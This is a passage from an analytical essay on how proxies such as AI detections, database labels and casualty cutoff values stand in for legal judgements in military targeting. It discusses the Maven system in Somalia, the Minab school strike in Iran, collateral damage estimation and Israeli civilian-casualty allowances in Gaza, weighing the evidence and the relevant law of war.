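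The investigation concludes that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. It acknowledges that other factors contributed to the rise, and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role across enough cases. A Palantir spokesperson replied that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The article contains no reply from the Pentagon.

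The military's earlier position provides no basis for comparison. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command, which runs the operations, maintained that hundreds of strikes and raids over more than a decade had caused only two civilian casualties, a woman and a child killed near El Buur in April 2018. According to The Intercept (2019), the command had first said that the strike killed five "terrorists" and that it assessed no civilians had died. No known evidence links the strike to Maven, but the reversal shows how much an official count can depend on the same inference that led to the attack.

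### Other explanations for the rise

Much of the increase in deaths corresponds to the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the larger number of strikes and 19 to the higher rate. Maven may have contributed to the deaths associated with more strikes, since its purpose was to find more targets faster.

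Shortly before Maven arrived, however, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, a strike there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those requirements and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military came to use private contractors more extensively. Looser rules would be expected to produce the pattern in the data, more strikes and more harm per strike, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effect from Maven's.

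Reporting may have changed too. The Intercept (2019) reported that Amnesty published a forensic investigation of five strikes in March 2019, after US attacks in Somalia had at least tripled. If researchers examined the later strikes more closely, they would have found more of the harm, and the recorded rate would have risen even if the true rate had not.

Chance could also explain the higher share of harmful strikes. About nine of the 64 strikes in one period were harmful (one in seven), compared with 31 to 33 of the 153 in the other (slightly more than one in five). If the underlying risk had been the same in both periods, a difference at least this large would appear roughly one time in four.

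The data are evidence against the claim that Maven made strikes so much safer that the benefit outweighed everything else, since the recorded rate should then have fallen. But they don't exclude a smaller benefit. If the looser rules alone would have raised the share of harmful strikes to one in four, and Maven lowered it to one in five, Airwars would have recorded the same figures. The Intercept's headline for Shabibi (2026), *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, is accurate about the sequence of events, but it suggests that AI caused the rise, which the investigation does not support.

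### Why evaluation after use is hard

Evaluating a proxy requires ground truth, which is often disputed in Somalia. When Airwars took over the records from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, the estimate of civilians killed since 2007 rose from 10–58 to 71–139, partly because Airwars included more ground operations and had new official documents. Estimates also differ by which incidents they include. The investigation's minimum for its four years is 104 deaths, yet Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 for almost nineteen years, most likely because it covers only declared or likely US actions, while the investigation covers all alleged ones. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* raises the concern that such broad criteria attribute other forces' strikes to the United States. Its evidence comes from 2023, so it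 does not show that the earlier figures are wrong.

Even a perfect casualty count would not show which strikes relied on the software. In February 2024 the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and the chief technology officer of US Central Command said that Maven had helped to identify them. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used AI in the targeting process, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether the strike that killed him was AI-assisted. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American civilian harm assessments and found none that examined the targeting technology.

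A fair test also needs enough similar strikes made without the software. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in the share of harmful strikes from 20 to 15 per cent, a study would need about 900 strikes in each group, whereas Airwars had 217 in total. The campaign in Iran was large enough, but if Maven supported almost every strike there, hardly any were made without it to compare.

Information about casualties is getting scarcer. Africa Command had announced 106 strikes in Somalia in 2026 by early December, but it stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025 (DeCamp, 2026, *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia as Trump Continues Record-Breaking Bombing*). The Pentagon has also cut staff at its centre for preventing civilian casualties and scrapped a database of civilian harm records, according to a report shared with The Intercept (2026).

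Britain has a similar gap. In *Autonomous military targeting*, published by the charity Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) criticised the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm while it plans autonomous targeting. The ministry keeps no central register of incidents or allegations and has concluded that it does not need one, according to a Guardian report quoted by Glenton (2026) in *Study shows UK military has no mechanisms to detect civilian casualties*. In its *UK MOD Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR) Baseline Study 2024/25* (2026), the ministry describes its legal obligations as embedded in how it plans and conducts operations. But Ceasefire, a civilian rights group, reads the same study as showing that adequate systems to track and investigate harm are missing, disused or unfit for a larger war. Britain has acknowledged killing one civilian in ten years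 of bombing Islamic State, according to Airwars' *Secrecy around UK military civilian harm ‘risks undermining public confidence’*. An official total of one cannot be used to show whether new targeting software increases or reduces civilian harm.

### The case that AI can reduce civilian harm

Lewis and Ilachinski of the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation that advises the US military, argue that militaries could use the same technology to protect civilians. They draw on the centre's analysis of about 2,000 incidents. In about half the cases where the military harmed civilians in Afghanistan, it had mistaken them for the target, although it had assumed that civilians were harmed because they were near a valid one. Better information might help with that mistake, whereas more precise weapons do not.

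They propose four uses as starting points:

- warning the crew when people move into the area around a target;
- comparing recent images with those behind the estimate of civilian harm, to catch changes such as extra vehicles beside a building;
- detecting that surveillance has lost a fighter's vehicle and begun following a civilian one;
- recognising protected symbols such as the red cross.

Detection models are much better suited to warning of people near a target than to identifying targets. A person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, so detecting a "person" is enough to justify a warning, without inferring membership in an armed group. A false alarm may delay a strike or lead to a missed target, whereas a false identification can kill a civilian.

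Militaries may not build such tools. Lewis and Ilachinski see no sign of armed forces seeking capabilities for their value in protecting civilians, and Just Security argues that developers train targeting models mainly on signs of a threat. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) accepts that decision support can help to protect civilians but warns that its speed and scale may increase harm. For example, if software halved the deaths per strike but tripled the number of strikes, total deaths would rise by half.

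The centre's best evidence of success comes from Afghanistan and does not involve AI. International forces there began tracking civilian harm in late 2008, and analysts used the records to recommend changes in tactics. Harm fell by 20 per cent within a year. This before-and-after comparison is open to some of the same objections as the Airwars one, but the records also let commanders respond to a rise in harm without first proving its cause. In January 2011 the analysts saw that the share of operations that harmed civilians was rising and alerted headquarters, which changed its procedures, and the share came back down. Lewis and Ilachinski caution that this share also depends on the terrain, the enemy's tactics and the type of operation.

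Good evidence that AI protects civilians would start with a log of every planned strike, recording what the model detected, what the analyst concluded from it and whether a warning delayed or stopped the attack. Cancelled attacks may be the software's main benefit, but strike counts such as Airwars' leave them out. A force could give the tool to some units before others under the same rules of engagement, then have outside investigators compare how often each group mistook civilians for targets. The agency that ran Maven already does part of this record-keeping by attaching a standard disclosure to AI-generated intelligence products. Just Security wants Congress to make the Pentagon disclose which targeting algorithms played a part in incidents of civilian harm. To calculate an error rate, evaluators would need the same information about strikes that harmed no civilians.

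## The Minab school strike: a database entry standing for a military objective

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Anonymous American officials say their forces struck the school by mistake, because an intelligence database still listed the building as part of the naval base next door. The proxy for a military objective was a label in a database record, which had probably been correct when somebody entered it. Unlike Lavender's scores or Maven's detections, it needed no machine learning.

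### The building and the attack

The school stood on the same block as buildings used by the naval arm of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), and had once been part of their compound. The New York Times (2026) concluded from satellite images that a fence separating the school from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. Nearby watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, and a painted sports field and blue and pink walls appeared. Human Rights Watch (2026) dates the dividing wall to between February and September 2016, whereas Newser, summarising The Washington Post, says walls were in place by 2015. On any of these dates, the school had been separate from the base for more than nine years by the time of the strike. It also had a website for years, according to Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

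The Post thought the school might still have had some link to the IRGC Navy, but such a link would not make it a lawful target. Under Article 52(2), a military objective must contribute effectively to military action, and a primary school does not do so merely because a navy pays for it.

The strike came at about 10:45 on a Saturday, the start of the Iranian working week. According to *When Intelligence Fails*, Orenstein's (2026) legal analysis for Just Security, between 170 and 264 pupils were at the school and three missiles landed in quick succession. After the first, the principal reportedly moved children into a prayer room and phoned their parents, and the second hit that room. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran counted two missiles, and in July AP (2026) still listed the number of munitions as unanswered. The United States is the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks, and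 a verified video shows one hitting the neighbouring base that day.

The death counts also differ. The figures below come from The New York Times; Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026); EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026); and CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, by Cohen.

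| Who gave the figure | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| UN fact-finding mission, September | 157 | 123 |
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 |
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 |
| Iranian officials, March | At least 175 | "Most" |
| UN communication citing information received, July | At least 168 | Not stated |

State media reported that 168 children died, while the July figure uses the same number for everyone who died. Some of the disagreement may come from people repeating the number without saying whom it covers. The mission's count is probably the best available, but AP found in July that no complete list of the dead existed yet.

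### How the label survived

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains the American database of potential targets, in which each target has a "basic encyclopedia" entry, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. The main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s, and people update it by hand. The Pentagon has long planned to replace it with MARS, a more automated system that uses machine learning.

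Katrina Manson described what happened to the Minab entry in a Bloomberg article of June 2026. InoSMI published it in Russian as *Обо всем знали* (2026) ("They knew about everything"), crediting The Wall Street Journal. Manson's unnamed sources say that an intelligence analyst reviewing possible targets in Iran noticed that the site had changed and now held a school. One source dates the analyst's note to 2019. The analyst entered the note in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database, so it never reached commanders. In the following years, staff rechecked the site several times and left the entry unchanged.

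At least two databases in which analysts record what they see in images have never been linked to the official database. Old entries were also common. In the mid-2010s, some target data for Syria were 10 to 20 years out of date, and starting in 2017, the intelligence agencies took more than a year to update several thousand old targets in North Korea.

Manson also cites a New York Times report that targeting staff used seven-year-old images. If so, the age of the images does not fully explain the mistake, because an image from 2019 would already have shown the wall and probably the sports field. Either nobody looked closely at it, or those who did trusted the label more than the image.

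In 2026 the DIA gave Central Command, the headquarters running the war, "target coding" that marked the building as military, and Central Command's officers then produced the coordinates. Cohen reports that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, these alerts were built into the platform staff use to develop targets, and CNN's sources said commanders ignored them for "expediency".

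People familiar with the operation gave The Washington Post a conflicting account. They said that the building's category was "factory" and that someone may have confused it with a nearby arms depot. If so, the label may never have been right, and a more recent date on the entry would not have helped. Only the unpublished investigation can settle which account is correct.

### What officials have said, and what is unknown about Maven

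American officials have conceded very little on the record. President Trump first blamed Iran, then said he didn't know enough, and in June told reporters, "I don't think it was us." In July he acknowledged that old intelligence or a mistake by American forces was possible, but suggested that images of missile fragments might be AI-generated. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told *60 Minutes* that "we never target civilians". Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, made the fullest admission on 19 May, when he testified that the incident "correlated" with an American strike. He also said that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026).

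Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that it had reached his command in April and that members of Congress demanded its release in July. In October, Bloomberg's sources said senior officials planned to hold it until after the midterm elections. The Pentagon had not announced a release date by 23 October.

Almost everything known about the cause therefore comes from unnamed people describing a review that outsiders have not seen. Their accounts of AI's part have changed. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which was probably an ordinary human one. Former military leaders told Semafor, in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that the base had probably long been on a target list and that the military used AI mostly for unknown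 or moving targets.

Bloomberg's investigation of September 2026, as EconoTimes summarises it, gives software a larger role. People involved in the internal review said that Maven recommended the site, among others, for the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Maven had also cut the time needed to draw up target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site. Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and to decisions about the specialists' role.

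The two accounts are compatible. Maven could have recommended a building because people had labelled it military years earlier. Nobody has made public how much difference the recommendation made. It is unclear whether Maven only ranked entries from an existing list, whether its display showed the age of the label or the warnings, and how long anyone looked at this target before approving it. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person made the final decision. That is likely, and Bloomberg did not report otherwise, but it doesn't show what that person checked.

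It is unclear how the first day would have been planned without Maven. The site might have been on the target list anyway, since the base was a known target. But The Decoder reports that Maven, with Anthropic's Claude model built into it, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Staff assembling the list by hand might have proposed fewer targets or opened more of the files. Maven may also have saved enough time to check the old entries, and commanders may have chosen to use that time on more targets.

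### A label for a present fact

Under Article 52(2), an object must contribute to military action at the time of the attack, and destroying it must offer a military advantage at that time. A label such as "military facility" records someone's past conclusion that the object contributes to military action. It doesn't record the advantage of destroying the object, which depends on what the attacker is trying to do that day.

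The difference between a label and a building's actual use hardly matters for a barracks that stays a barracks, which is why militaries can use such labels at all. But labels become less reliable with time, because a building's use can change while its label stays the same. If a database holds 1,000 buildings correctly labelled as military, and each year 1 per cent of those still in military use pass into civilian use, 10 labels will be wrong after one year and about 96 after ten.

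A test that compares targeting software with the database would miss all 96 errors, because it would count the wrong labels as right answers. Software that reproduced every label would score 100 per cent. To find the errors, testers would need ground truth gathered separately, such as a recent image or report for each building in a sample. The age of a label also helps identify likely errors, since in this example an entry confirmed last year is about a tenth as likely to be wrong as one confirmed ten years ago.

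The mistake at Minab came at a different stage from the mistake that led to the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In Belgrade, the CIA used old maps and took the embassy for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. At Minab, on the main account, the missiles hit the building the planners had chosen, but the planners were wrong about what it was, so more accurate weapons or coordinates would not have helped. In both cases the military assumed that an intelligence agency had kept its records current. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress in 1999 that "database maintenance" had suffered as the agency's staff was spread thin.

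The wrong label can also distort the proportionality assessment. Orenstein points out that an officer who believed the building was an unoccupied military facility might have expected few civilian casualties. That estimate would have looked acceptable only because it was based on the same false entry.

### Duty to verify, doubt and reasonable mistake

Orenstein treats both the definition of military objectives and the duty to verify targets as customary law, which binds the United States even without the treaty. He adds that the Pentagon's own *Law of War Manual* presumes schools to be civilian.

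In the United States' defence, its officers used the official database, which a specialist agency maintains for this purpose, and no commander can personally re-establish every fact in it. The building had belonged to a real base, and the rest of that base was a lawful target. In the first hours of a war there are many targets and little time, and the law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them. On the American reading, an attack satisfies the rule of distinction if the commander reasonably and in good faith believes the target is lawful, even if that belief is false. The refresh of the North Korean targets shows that updating a whole database is slow. The introduction to *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (Boothby, 2026) raises the point that Iran also shares some responsibility if it put a school beside a naval base. Amnesty International (2026) called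 on Iran to move civilians away from military objectives as far as feasible.

However, the target was a fixed building, and the United States and Israel chose the day the war began, so much of the time pressure was their own doing. The building's conversion to a school was visible in commercial satellite images, and one American analyst had already recorded it. Orenstein argues that "everything feasible" requires, at a minimum, reasonably current data, and finds a label so many years old hard to reconcile with that standard. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* identifies serious violations of the duty to take precautions, based on the preliminary findings. Human Rights Watch (2026) said that the case "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". Any wrongdoing by Iran in placing the school there would not release an attacker from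 its own duties towards the civilians inside.

Wolf's balance of benefit and burden has to be applied to the whole list, because nobody knew in advance which entry was wrong. It would be unfair to weigh 157 lives against the few minutes needed to look at one image. If an analyst needs an hour to compare a target with a recent image, and there are 1,000 targets for the first day, checking them all would take 25 analysts a week. The New York Times reports that the DIA and the agency that supplies satellite imagery have dozens, even hundreds, of analysts at military commands. On these assumptions, the check was feasible and would have been worth making even if the school was the only error it found. Refreshing the North Korean targets took far longer, but that work included collecting new images and other intelligence.

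The presumption for schools is harder to apply. Article 52(3) operates "in case of doubt", and an officer who reads "military facility" in an official record may have none. An unqualified but outdated label can therefore stop the rule from applying to a building it should have protected. If only the officer's doubt counts, a military benefits from keeping its analysts' notes away from its planners. It makes more sense to ask what the organisation as a whole had reason to doubt. By that test, the analyst's note and the warnings that the data were old were each enough to raise doubt.

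Those warnings are also the main weakness in the defence of reasonable mistake. Relying on an official database may be reasonable in general, but it is much less so after an alert that the entry needs to be verified again, when the target is a building and there is time to check. If CNN's sources are right, the United States probably breached the duty to verify. If they are wrong, and no warning reached anyone who could act on it, the failure lies more with those who designed and maintained the records than with those who approved the strike. Orenstein already thought the problem systemic in March, before the note and the warnings were reported.

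The UN mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. According to UN News' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), the crime was launching indiscriminate attacks, and the school was "clearly identifiable". Shalev quotes similar wording from the mission's report. EconoTimes instead reports that the crime was making a civilian object the object of attack. The distinction matters because, in Orenstein's view, an error from old database entries falls well short of intentionally attacking a civilian object. Amnesty argued in March that the strike might amount to "recklessly launching an indiscriminate attack", depending on what had gone wrong.

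### Central Command's changes

By September, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System, according to *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), The Yeshiva World's account of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has also added more intelligence from public sources and tightened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Maven still cannot correct the official databases by itself.

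This is an independent check only if the second system uses evidence other than the database. Several people, including lawyers, were supposed to check the Minab target before the strike, but Orenstein notes that a legal review based on the DIA's old classification would not have revealed the error. A software check based on the same classification would miss it too. If two reviewers each checked the 96 wrong labels against separate, fresh evidence and each missed one in ten, about one label would get past both. If both used only the database, all 96 would pass, and planners would have two approvals for each instead of one.

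The new checks are better than that because they use open sources, which are a different kind of evidence. Comparing the Minab entry with the school's website could have revealed the conflict. Even a system that uses only existing records can be useful if it detects a contradiction between two of them or flags an old entry. Such a system might have connected the analyst's note to the target entry if it had access to both.

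This protection is incomplete, however, because not every school has a website and public information can become unavailable in wartime. In March, Amnesty called on Iran to restore internet access for its 92 million people. A language model that receives the official label together with the new evidence may also favour the label, as a person might. Developers could reduce that risk by having the model classify the building before it is given the label, then comparing its classification with the label. The published accounts don't show whether Maven works this way.

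The analyst's 2019 note failed because it stayed in a tool with no link to the official database. Similarly, if Maven flags a building as a school and nobody changes the official entry, the next planner who uses the database without Maven will still see the old label.

More alerts also don't help if commanders may ignore them. The reported warnings before the strike were roughly the right kind but did not stop it. A firmer rule would bar any strike on a fixed target whose label is older than a set limit until a named person has confirmed its present use from recent evidence. This would slow some strikes and prevent others. It would also require Central Command to learn quickly from its error, which it seems to have done only in part. Cohen's sources say that it restricted access to interviews with those involved while strikes on Iran continued, and that as of early July it had not ordered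 the usual final stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the intelligence on a strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage. Central Command has published no figures on how many outdated entries the new checks have found or missed.

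## Casualty cutoff values: a number standing for proportionality

The proportionality rule may forbid an attack even on a correctly identified target because of the expected harm to civilians nearby. No sensor can detect whether that harm would be "excessive", so some forces compare an estimate of civilian casualties with a fixed number. The US military called this number the non-combatant casualty cutoff value, and Israeli officers have described similar allowances in Gaza.

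### The three parts of the rule

The proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I covers expected civilian deaths, civilian injuries, damage to civilian objects, or a combination of these. A commander has to predict both that harm and the "concrete and direct military advantage", then judge whether the harm would be excessive in relation to the advantage. Whether that decision is lawful depends on the information reasonably available beforehand, so a bad outcome does not by itself make an attack unlawful.

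Expected harm is largely a question of fact, and software can help estimate it, for instance by calculating how many people are in a building and how far a blast will reach. Military advantage is only partly factual. A program might estimate the chance that a bomb will destroy a bridge, but the value of destroying it depends on the commander's plan and on what the enemy does next.

Deciding whether the harm is "excessive" is a value judgement. There is no common unit for comparing lives with a bridge, and the treaty sets no ratio between them. Lawyers ask what a reasonable military commander would have decided, and two reasonable commanders could disagree. Even if the harm would not be excessive, the commander must take feasible precautions, such as using a smaller bomb that would do the same job.

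### From floor space to casualties

US military staff predict civilian harm with a procedure called collateral damage estimation. The most detailed public description is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction to all US forces.

The procedure has five levels. At the first, an analyst draws a zone around the target wide enough for the effects of almost any conventional American weapon. If no civilian building or other protected object lies inside, the estimate is normally "low" and the analysis stops. Otherwise the analyst tries smaller zones, first for guided weapons in general, then for one particular weapon, and then for that weapon with a fuse that makes it explode underground or inside the target. At the first three levels, a person standing in the open at the edge of the zone still has some chance of a serious wound,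 though less than 10 per cent.

Analysts estimate casualties only at the fifth level, which they reach if civilian objects remain inside the smallest zone or if the target itself also serves civilians. For each building affected, the formula is:

casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The density comes from a table of building types, such as houses, schools and hospitals, with separate figures for day, night and special events. The casualty factor is the share of those people likely to be killed or injured, and is either 1.0 or 0.25. For a building near the target, it is usually 0.25 if only the outer half of the zone reaches the building and 1.0 if the inner half does.

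Suppose a two-storey apartment block beside the target has 10,000 square feet of floor space, 40 per cent of it inside the zone, and the table gives eight people per 1,000 square feet at night. The affected part then holds 32 people. If only the outer half of the zone reaches the block, the estimate is 8 casualties. If the aim point moves slightly closer, so that the inner half also reaches the block, the estimate rises to at least 32.

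The building's type is a proxy for the number of people inside. The table uses maximum densities for normal activities, so it often overestimates occupancy, but it can badly underestimate it when displaced families crowd into an apartment. Analysts may replace the table's figure with observations of a particular building. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting specialist, told Defense Daily in 2021 that his team had used old census figures for Iraq in 2003, and that he had since worked on estimating populations from mobile-phone data. Machine learning could improve such inputs without changing the formula.

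The instruction states that the method does not account for cars and pedestrians that pass by unpredictably, weapons that malfunction, or secondary explosions, such as those from ammunition stored in the target. Under the instruction, staff must never present the result as a precise "casualty count". The instruction also notes that most incidents of collateral damage come from misidentifying the target, which the method cannot detect because it assumes the target has been identified correctly.

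An American strike in Mosul in March 2017 shows how wrong a casualty estimate can be. The bomb was meant for two snipers on the second floor of a building, but it set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. The officer who approved the strike did not know civilians were inside. The military's investigator wrote that if the officer had known, he would have assessed proportionality very differently and would not have approved the attack.

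One such case can't show whether the estimates are usually too low. That would require comparing predictions with outcomes over many strikes, and Garlasco said that the Pentagon never did this, partly because its investigations on the ground had stopped in 2015. A Pentagon spokesman replied that it was generally not practical to isolate how well one tool reduces casualties. That is true, but the military doesn't need to isolate a tool's effect to check whether strikes with an estimate of 8 cause about 8 casualties on average. It only needs to count the casualties. Larry Lewis, of the Center for Naval Analyses, said that such statistics were practical, and necessary because predicted and actual harm differed.

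### The cutoff value

The 2015 instruction defines the cutoff value as a threshold for expected casualties. If the estimate exceeded it, the regional command had to send the target to the defence secretary or the president for review, unless they had delegated that authority. The operation's rules of engagement set the cutoff. If an estimate was above the cutoff at night but not by day, the analyst could mark the target "day attack only", and it then needed no higher approval. "Casualties" here includes the injured, although officers and journalists often describe the cutoff as a number of deaths.

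Peter Gersten, a retired air force colonel, gave Defense Daily an account of the cutoff value's origin. On 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan, an armed drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar leaving his house with four people. Gersten's team was sure they were bodyguards, but a military lawyer in Florida said they might be civilians and stopped the strike. Some months later, according to Gersten, Central Command held a conference to agree on casualty cutoffs in advance, so that a commander with a cutoff of six could strike despite the presence of four people of unknown status. The cutoff made it less important to establish whether such people were civilians.

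The limit was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The term "cutoff value" was in use by 2011. During the campaign against Islamic State, the value for most targets was zero for much of the Obama administration, until the rules loosened at the end of 2016. The Pentagon dropped cutoff values in 2018, and its spokesman said it had not found them "either effective or useful".

Some of the strongest defenders of the cutoff work to protect civilians. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch said the cutoff forced people to discuss acceptable casualties, and Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, said strong evidence suggested that lower cutoffs led to less civilian harm. David Deptula, a retired general, objected that a cutoff of zero went far beyond what the law requires and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities.

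Damage estimation itself continues. According to a Joint Chiefs of Staff syllabus (2026), analysts still take a five-day course in it, under the July 2024 edition of the instruction. It is unclear whether cutoff values have returned.

### A cutoff of ten

Suppose that a force sets its cutoff at 10 civilian deaths and considers two attacks.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A lookout whom the enemy will replace tomorrow | The command post directing an offensive |
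| Expected civilian deaths | 8 | 12 |
| Military advantage | Trivial | Decisive |
| Result under the cutoff | Local commander may approve | Must go to a higher authority |
| Result under the proportionality rule | May be unlawful | May be lawful |

The cutoff ranks the attacks in the wrong order because it contains no information about military advantage. A force could reduce the problem by setting different values for different classes of target, as the United States did. Gersten said the value was 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. But advantage also varies within a class. Killing a junior commander may bring a large advantage on the morning of an attack and almost none a week later.

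Attacks with the same estimate of 8 can also carry very different risks. In one attack, it may be nearly certain that about eight people will die. In another, there may be an 80 per cent chance that nobody dies and a 20 per cent chance that 40 people do, perhaps because families shelter in the basement one night in five. Both attacks pass the cutoff because the average is 8 in each (0.2 × 40 = 8 for the second). If the force carries out ten attacks of the second kind, the chance that at least one kills 40 people is about 89 per cent.

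The treaty refers to the harm that an attack "may be expected to cause", which need not mean an average. A commander who knows about the one-in-five chance may well conclude that 40 deaths are foreseeable. The commander can also send a drone to look for people entering the basement, or wait a night. Someone who sees only the figure 8 has no reason to do either. Software could help by reporting the range of outcomes and the assumption behind the worst one, and a force could require higher approval for any attack with, for example, more than a 5 per cent chance of exceeding 10 deaths. That rule would be a better trigger for review, but it would still not take the military advantage into account.

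### The allowances reported in Gaza

The Israeli officers who described Lavender, the software that scored Gazans as possible militants, also described fixed allowances for civilian deaths. Two of them told +972 Magazine that in the first weeks of the war, the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative. Fortune reported their claim that the systems for estimating how many other people were in a house were often inaccurate.

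In December 2024, The New York Times reported that an Israeli order issued after the attack of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers strike a wide range of targets when a strike risked killing up to 20 civilians (summarised in Reuters, *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*). For some senior Hamas leaders, the authorised risk exceeded 100 civilians. According to Common Dreams (2024), the same investigation found that an order of 8 October also allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. The military later removed the daily limit. Nukta reported that the newspaper also found the military had assessed the risk to civilians with a "crude statistical model".

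These allowances are far above the values Gersten remembered, but the comparison is imperfect because the campaigns differed and a strike that reached the American cutoff could still go ahead with approval, which Gersten said he always received.

In its reply to the newspaper, the IDF denied giving a "sweeping authority" to endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike. It said that every commander must assess the proportionality of every strike. It had earlier told the Guardian that such assessments "are not made categorically" and that its policy had stayed the same throughout the war. According to Country News' *Israel loosened rules at start of Gaza war*, the military acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October but maintained that it kept to the law. The Cipher Brief's *Correcting the Record on the IDF and Lethal Targeting* defends the change as a decision to let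 tactical commanders approve attacks with higher expected civilian casualties than before.

These accounts disagree more about how officers used the orders than about what the orders permitted. An officer allowed to approve strikes with up to 20 expected deaths can still be required to weigh each strike. But the officers who spoke to +972 Magazine said that the army applied the allowance to all suspected junior militants, whatever their rank or importance, without examining each case. A record of refusals would be the best evidence of whether officers weighed each strike. If they often rejected strikes with estimates of 5 or 10 deaths because the target was unimportant, the cutoff limited their authority without replacing their judgement, but if they almost never did, it served in practice as permission for any strike within the limit.

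Outcomes provide only indirect evidence. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* cites 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people in October 2023. One would expect this under a high allowance, but the dead may include fighters, and the count does not show what the officers had estimated beforehand. Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, also argued that mid-level officers might have read the daily limit as a "quota", according to Ynetnews.

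A fixed allowance is also set as if every target were correctly identified. Suppose an army makes 100 strikes from a list that is 90 per cent correct, and each strike kills 15 bystanders. The strikes kill 90 militants and 1,510 civilians, including the ten people wrongly listed, or about 17 civilians for each militant. A proper assessment would discount the expected advantage for the chance that the target is misidentified, and again for the chance that the target is not at home.

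### Does the number only decide who approves?

Defenders say cutoffs allocate authority without changing the law. On this view, an attack below the cutoff must still satisfy the proportionality rule, and the number only determines whether a colonel or the defence secretary applies it. The American instruction mostly supports this view. It says that nothing in the method changes a commander's rights and obligations under the law of war, and treats the estimate as one input among many. Graham (2018), in *The Non-combatant Casualty Cut-off Value*, also argues that critics who call the cutoff a war crime overlook the mental element that the Rome Statute requires. That is a persuasive reason not to treat setting a number as a crime, but it doesn't show that staff who use the number reach lawful decisions.

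The instruction's wording suggests how the legal question can be left out. It lists five questions that staff must answer before any attack. The fifth is whether the harm would be excessive in relation to the advantage, and whether the decision must go to a higher level. The chapter on casualty estimates repeats only the part about the higher level. It restates the legal rule a few lines later, but an analyst who follows the procedure can answer the shortened question by comparing two numbers.

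Gersten's recollections support both sides. When he expected to exceed the cutoff, he would wake the head of Central Command and ask for a value of 15, and he said he was always told to do what he thought best. He then relied on his own judgement of proportionality, which is how the cutoff's defenders say strikes above it should be decided. But if the answer never varied, the higher approval added little scrutiny. For strikes below the cutoff, his account is worse for the defenders' case, because he said the cutoff originated with commanders who wanted a number they could use to tell lawyers to "stand down". These are one officer's memories, some of them 20 years old, and the lawyers may remember it differently.

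Dorsey sees the cutoff as one step in a long move by militaries towards translating legal and ethical judgements into numbers. Her history starts in Vietnam, where the United States measured its progress by scoring villages on factors such as enemy presence and government control. The scores looked objective but rested on subjective and sometimes manipulated reports. The habit of treating what one can measure as all that matters became known as the McNamara fallacy, after the defence secretary of the time. Later steps included damage estimation, networked warfare, drone strikes based on patterns of behaviour, and casualty cutoffs. In her account, AI adds speed and scale to an existing habit, which leaves less time to consider what the numbers omit.

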